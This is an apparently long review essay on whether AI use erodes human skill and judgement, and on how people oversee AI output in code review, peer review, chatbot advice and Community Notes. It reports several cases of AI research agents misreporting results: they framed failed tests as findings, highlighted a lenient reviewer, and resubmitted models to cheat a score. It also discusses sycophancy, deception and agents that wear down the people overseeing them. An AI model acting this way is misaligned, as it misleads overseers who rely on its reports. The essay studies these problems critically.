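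The evidence for a lasting effect is weak. Only 18 people took part in the session in which participants switched methods. Those who had always written unaided had practised three times, while former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time, so the difference could reflect practice. In a published comment on the study, Milan Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and missing details that make the work hard to reproduce. Weaker connectivity may also only reflect less effort while a machine was doing most of the writing, which isn't itself a loss of skill.

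### People who learned from AI

In other trials, people who used AI learned more. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, in a mathematics experiment with 274 people, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help. Help written by human tutors did no better than ChatGPT's. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard students study one physics topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor, usually in less time. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* lists four recent randomised trials of tutoring platforms that use AI and concludes that they can produce learning gains.

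The longest record comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and professionals later began training with similar programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made over 71 years, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. According to *Cognitive Debt*, the philosopher Andy Clark takes this as a sign that players explored neglected possibilities instead of just copying the machine.

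Some of the gain probably comes from copying. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the early part of the game, where they can study common positions in advance, and that their moves became more like the program's. The researchers also used an AI to judge the moves, which favours players who learned from AI. This is a minor problem in Go, because the programs do win. In a field where nobody can confirm that the AI is right, researchers who used it as the standard would count people as improving whenever they came to agree with it.

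Go professionals also show that people can improve and still fall behind AI. They play better than any earlier generation, but they can't beat the best programs in an even game.

### What separates the gains from the losses

The effect on unaided skill seems to depend mainly on whether people still do the part of the work that builds it. GPT Base let pupils skip the reasoning, whereas GPT Tutor made them attempt it. Go players can study with a program at home but compete without one, so they have a strong reason to understand what it shows them.

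A similar pattern may exist in programming contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any ban on AI. It compared their records with those of entrants to two major competitions that forbid AI and supervise people in person. The results fit the idea that people who use AI alongside their own practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it to replace practice do not. But users chose their own approach, and stronger programmers may have been more likely to keep practising.

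AI help can include the answer and still teach, as ChatGPT's worked solutions did in the mathematics experiment. Complete beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling alone, while people who know a little can benefit from trying first. The quality of the help also matters. GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and GPT Base didn't, so the Turkish trial can't show exactly how much of the difference came from giving hints instead of answers.

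People don't always like the designs that help them learn. In one decision experiment, software that made people think about the AI's recommendation before accepting it reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they disliked using it. Developers who go by user satisfaction may therefore favour designs that teach less, just as they may favour AI that flatters.

### Judgement as a stock built by practice

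The economist Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, gives a simple model of how this could affect judgement. He treats judgement as a stock, something that people build up through practice and gradually lose without it:

Jₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Jₜ + L

Here Jₜ is a person's judgement now, δ is the share that fades each year, and L is what the year's practice adds. People add to L by putting a problem into their own words, revising, checking claims against evidence and getting feedback. A written report has value today, and writing it also adds to the judgement its author will have next year. An editor can reasonably care only about the report, but a university training first-year students should also care about their future judgement.

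Fourie distinguishes letting AI handle the wording from letting it make the first attempt to state the problem. A researcher who writes slowly in English may lose little by letting AI polish her sentences. If she asks it to explain her evidence before she has tried to, she gives up the practice that builds judgement. AI can also increase L, for example by finding a contradiction in her draft for her to fix.

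The damage could appear slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's judgement starts at 100, a tenth of it fades each year, and practice adds 10 a year, so it stays constant. The person then hands half of that practice to AI without replacing it.

| Time since practice halved | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 98.7 |
| 1 year | 95.0 |
| 5 years | 79.5 |
| 10 years | 67.4 |
| Eventually | 50.0 |

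A test after three months would show almost no decline, although the person will eventually lose half their judgement. The table treats the value of practice as fixed, but in the full model it also depends on how much judgement someone already has.

This helps to explain the Turkish results, since pupils who asked for answers did less of the practice that adds to L. It explains the Polish results much less well. The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth in three months, even though they did at least 648 unaided examinations in that time, down from 795. A stock built over an average of 27 years shouldn't shrink that fast when most of the practice continues. If AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how carefully the doctors looked. That would also fit the Norwegian results, because a habit of attention can recover more quickly than a lost skill.

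One of Fourie's predictions has less support. He expects AI to narrow the gaps between people while they use it but widen the gaps in what they can do alone, provided that weaker learners leave more of the thinking to it. In the Turkish trial, both AI programs narrowed the spread of practice scores, but neither had a clear effect on the spread of exam scores.

People's judgement also depends on shared knowledge. Fourie describes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) in which the effort people put into their own problems adds to that knowledge. When AI gives good advice, each person sensibly makes less effort, so shared knowledge can fall towards zero even while individuals keep making good decisions. That would be a serious problem for anyone who later had to judge whether the AI's advice was still good, but so far the result is only theoretical.

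In Fourie's model, "judgement" covers more than researchers have tested. They have studied mathematics problems, polyp detection and Go moves, which all have checkable answers. Nobody has measured whether people who ask AI for moral or political advice become worse at thinking about such questions alone.

### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the worry about lost skill to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

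1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue.
2. The person gets tired of approving requests and starts to accept them without much thought.
3. Because the agent does the work, the person gets less practice and loses track of what is going on.
4. Developers treat the approvals as a sign of success and train the next system on them. That system gets better at producing summaries that tired people accept.

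The third step comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine handles all the routine cases, people step in only for the rare and difficult ones, and they have had little recent practice. In the fourth step, people pay less attention, so their approval is no longer a reliable proxy for whether anyone has checked the work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its argument combines reviewer fatigue, which a night's sleep may fix, with loss of skill, which takes practice to reverse. The colonoscopy results fit fatigue better than loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the brain recordings from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which are too uncertain to add much.

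Overseeing AI can improve people's skills. In a study by Jain and colleagues, reviewers got better at unaided fact-checking over several rounds of judging an AI's sentences. They had to look up evidence and reach their own verdicts. So the claim that oversight weakens people's skills is more plausible when they simply approve an AI's output than when they check it themselves.

Several of the proposed remedies would make oversight more active. A reviewer could record an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation, regularly do some of the work without AI, or switch between tasks to stay alert. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to such measures, since reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

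They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only need to evaluate search results, whereas agents act on their behalf, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first point is a sound reason not to assume that people will adapt. The second needs measurements of how fast reviewers improve, which the paper doesn't provide.

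### How long is long enough?

Most of the evidence comes from tests that took place very soon after people used AI.

| Study | Time using AI | When the unaided test took place |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils | Part of a 90-minute session, four times | Same session |
| Programmers | A single session | Straight afterwards |
| Essay writers | Three sessions | Within about four months |
| Polish doctors | About three months | On other days in the same three months |
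| Norwegian doctors | About 100 or more examinations for most | About four to six months later, on average |
| Go professionals | Several years | Tournaments throughout |

A test in the same session can show that people learned less that day, but not whether they would catch up the following week or fall further behind as each lesson built on the last. The same limit applies to good results, including the doubled learning in the Harvard trial, because people can do well just after a lesson and forget most of it within a month.

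Three months is much too short to detect a slow loss of judgement, though it is long enough to detect a change in how carefully doctors look. In a longer study described by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection didn't decline over three years of AI use, but doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) found that people who used satellite navigation more had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but they retested only 13 people.

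*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of university studies, found no clear difference between the effects of shorter and longer programmes that use AI. This doesn't show how long the effects last, because the length of a programme is different from the delay before a test without AI. A student can use AI for a whole term without anyone checking how much of the learning remains a year later.

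Failure to acquire a skill will take longest to detect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are developing them. Someone who began medical school in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, will usually finish specialist training in the 2030s. Until then, most specialists who check AI's work will have learned to do that work without AI.

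## What has been observed in working use

In ordinary use, AI systems change every few months and produce a growing amount of work. Records from companies, conferences and websites show how people cope, but they rarely include correct answers against which to check people's judgements.

### How fast capability has grown

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year.

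The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time was 165 days, or growth of about 4.6 times a year. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. In March METR corrected its statistical method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the strongest model it had tested had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

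A time horizon also doesn't measure how hard the work is to judge. Most of the tasks are in software, and a program can score many of them. The trend is a rough stand-in for capability in the growth-rate condition, but to estimate either exponent, researchers would also need records of human review over the same period.

### More code than reviewers could read

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a "pull request", which colleagues normally read before the change is merged. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

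| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. AI doesn't account for all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and other things changed at the company. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 46 per cent by April 2026, and that most of that gain built up gradually with use.

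Meanwhile the number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a little over a year later. People reviewed about 89 of the original 100 and commented on about 39. Of the later 310, they reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. So although people reviewed and commented on more pull requests than before, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

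Over roughly the same period, METR's trend implies time horizons grew at least sevenfold. Nobody can convert that figure into a number of reviewers, but human reviewing clearly grew much more slowly than the tools' capability or the amount of code.

The officer's target was a proxy for productivity, but He and colleagues found few signs that developers had gamed it. Developers could have split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The target's weakness was that it left out review, so a pull request counted the same whether a colleague had studied it for an hour or approved it without comment.

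### Why flat revert rates don't settle the quality of review

The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, although it might have risen if weaker review had let more bad code through. The proportion that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. In the two weeks after merging a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature.

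This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about whether reviewers were catching faults, because people revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose 1 per cent of changes are faulty and people later notice half of those faults, so they revert 0.5 per cent of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 2 per cent but people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 0.5 per cent.

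He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Reverts don't capture outages, or code that works today but will be hard to change later. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all requests, which could point to a problem. The researchers didn't have the company's records of reported faults, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

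Some of the evidence about reviewers is more encouraging. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that people were about as likely to review those written with AI as the others. Reviewers also wrote about 9 per cent more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. So they were still paying attention to AI's work, but they had too much of it to read. The company then let AI tools approve some changes by themselves, which shortened the wait without adding any human judgement.

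This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. He and his colleagues regard its gain in output as an upper bound on what others should expect. It is unknown whether its loss of review is also extreme.

### Polished papers and AI reviewers

Scientific reviewers have a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that they used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which did little harm when writing well took months. Now that AI makes competent prose easy to produce, clear prose no longer separates good papers from bad. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, an idea he published in October 2026 and hasn't yet tested. He also expects that AI will eventually write and review most papers.

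AI reviewers already find real faults in scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes how 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9 per cent of the time, while two human reviewers did so 3.4 per cent of the time. An editor who replaces three human reviewers with three AI ones therefore gets a narrower range of opinions.

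People can also find AI reviews useful without changing their minds. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which 53.9 per cent of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that one had changed their view of a paper. The low second figure doesn't necessarily mean the reviews failed, since a review can confirm a sound judgement, but ratings of usefulness are a poor measure of whether people judged better.

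### Research that experts rejected, and research that beat them

A developer can cheaply generate a hundred AI-written papers, submit them all and announce the one that a conference accepts. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data has changed in a way that makes a model unreliable. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. For each paper, one of the original authors then reviewed the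 agent's version.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after a few weak tests on small or artificial datasets. They then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

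AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the same faults that the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not change their approach. One more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this prominently in their final reports. The harsher AI reviewers had only bad papers to judge, so it isn't clear whether they could recognise good research.

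Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A further run with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failings, but developers have since released stronger models. The engineering result is a reason not to underestimate them, because before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

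AI did much better when people had already turned the problem into a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of Claude agents looked for ways to train ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception, out of small language models. The researchers chose three to five public tests for each fault. An agent's score was the geometric mean, across those tests, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that its method closed. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest test.

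The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on larger models. The researchers then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because each AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, whereas the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

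| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Answer an open research question | Reduce a known fault in a model |
| Who set the standard | Experts who had worked on the same question | Researchers who chose the tests |
| Who applied it | An author of the original paper | Programs and AI graders |
| Outcome | Both papers rejected | AI beat the best human idea on all seven faults |

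These results fit together if AI is better at raising a score than at deciding what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests and let AI search for methods. For that to work, people have to know which faults to test for. The researchers point out that a fault that first appears in a more capable model has no test yet, so the agents have no score to improve.

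Scoring also gives the agents an incentive to cheat. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The reported results include none of these attempts, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which AI produces safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system, confident that it was safe. Kirgis's reviewers found errors because they had spent months on the same questions, and few AI-written papers will have such reviewers.

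### When users hand over their judgement

Code and research papers go to people whose job is to check them, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner usually has nobody to check the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which holds the records, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

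They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from the truth or from their own values:

- **Reality distortion**, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion**, when a user asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion**, when a user lets Claude make personal decisions or script them, such as the exact words of a message to a partner.

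A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger one rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked mainly from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

They also compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, and over 95 per cent were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe.

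Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. People were most likely to hand over their judgement on questions with no settled answer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health or society, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for some 40 per cent of use.

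All these figures measure potential harm. A conversation can count because the user asked for a moral verdict, even if the verdict was wise and the user would have agreed with it on reflection. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it at once, sometimes saying "it wasn't me".

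The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement during that week. This isn't very reassuring, because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone who had slowly adopted Claude's idea of fairness would probably not complain about it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain the increase. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users have reason to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't attribute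 the rise to any one cause.

Users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with potential for distortion than to conversations in general. The same was true when they appeared to have accepted something false. Ratings were lower than usual when people had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, probably because many already regretted it. Training on such ratings could reward mistakes that users don't notice, as it could with sycophantic advice.

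It is less clear whether this happens in training. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, the researchers generated 32 replies to each and picked the best using an Anthropic preference model, which predicts what people will approve of. This did not much change the share of replies that encouraged people to hand over their judgement.

The study also has no comparison with what these users would have done without AI. Some might have gone to a better source of advice, and others to a worse one. The study shows that a small proportion of people hand over judgements about values to AI and that they often like the result, but it doesn't show whether their judgement is getting worse.

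### How Community Notes selects notes

The largest tool in regular use built specifically to help the public judge claims is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes with sources to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

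A simple vote wouldn't achieve this. Suppose 20 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. All 20 on the left and nobody on the right like the first note, while 13 on the left and 7 on the right like the second. Each note has 20 supporters out of 30, but only the second is likely to appear, because it has support from both sides.

To tell them apart, the system looks for the combination of numbers that best explains everyone's ratings:

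rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates raters' viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. If only one side likes a note, viewpoint explains most of its support and its helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain that support. The system also pulls every score towards zero, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to outweigh the pull.

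Agreement between opponents is a better proxy for accuracy than popularity within one group. But both sides can share a mistake, and an accurate note can fail to win agreement because one side dislikes it.

### What AI-written notes achieved

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rated them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025.

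Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on the live Community Notes site for three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it wrote with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Both researchers had previously written papers with the Community Notes team.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to everyone | 13.1% | 18.0% |
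| Judged not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Would be shown, using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4%* | 1.9%* |

*The difference could easily be chance.

X showed fewer of the AI notes, but the comparison was unfair because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had asked for a note. They usually started later and collected fewer ratings as a result. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, politically neutral people scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on average than the human notes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was similar among left-leaning people but only about 0.01 among right-leaning people.

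AI has since become a major contributor to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day grew by 86 per cent in the year after they admitted AI writers. In June 2026 their own AI writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, while using only 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings.

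It uses so few ratings because the team designed it to save volunteers' time. Other models predict which posts will end up with a successful note and reject weak drafts. Once a published note has at least three ratings, another model can delete it if it looks likely to fail. X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit, and raises the limit for writers whose notes do well. The software company in He's study was also short of human attention and let some changes through without any, but Community Notes still shows no note until enough people have rated it.

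The increase in notes is probably a real benefit, but its size is uncertain. Among posts with a successful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that AI adds to what people write. But some volunteers may have seen an adequate AI note and decided not to write their own. Comparing the site before and after the change can't separate these explanations.

The lack of evidence on accuracy is a more serious gap. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 per cent of the notes examined about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI to write them. The new AI writer learns from what volunteers have rated as helpful, and its designers judge it by further ratings. Its notes could therefore come to seem more neutral and better sourced without becoming more accurate. Requiring approval from people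 who disagree with one another makes this harder, but independent fact-checkers would have to examine a sample of AI notes to rule it out.

Approved notes are also not evidence that readers have become better judges. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent once a post had a note. That helps to limit the spread of a false claim, but a reader who ignores one false claim because of a note may be just as easily misled by the next claim.

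### Programmes to build reasoning tools, and who would use them

Other projects are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, ran a twelve-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning. It paid researchers and software developers to build tools that help people work out what is true and coordinate. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has invited proposals for AI that improves forecasting and sound reasoning.

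Such programmes can fill a gap in the market, because a prototype that helps people think may have no obvious customer. They typically produce a working demonstration first. A tool that maps the arguments in a planning dispute may run well and impress the people who try it, yet residents who use it may make no better decisions than those who read the council's report. To measure the benefit, its makers would need a comparison group and a standard other than whether users liked it. Community Notes has gone further than most such tools, with many users and published data, but the evidence on it is still mainly about approval and sharing.

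A useful tool also needs someone willing to adopt it. Insurers and investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, so they have a reason to pay for better ones. The software company had a strong reason to adopt AI reviewers because they kept its output moving, but its target gave it no comparable reason to pay for tools that would help people review more slowly and carefully. Individuals may be even less interested if they prefer a chatbot that settles a question to one that helps them think it through.

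Community Notes avoided this last problem because X built it into the site, so readers see notes without having to choose or install anything. Governments could likewise make a tool part of public consultations, and AI companies could build one into their chatbots. But the organisations best placed to spread such a tool are often the ones whose measures it would lead people to question. A company that ranks posts by engagement can accept notes on individual posts much more easily than a tool that helps users ask whether engagement is the right thing to maximise.
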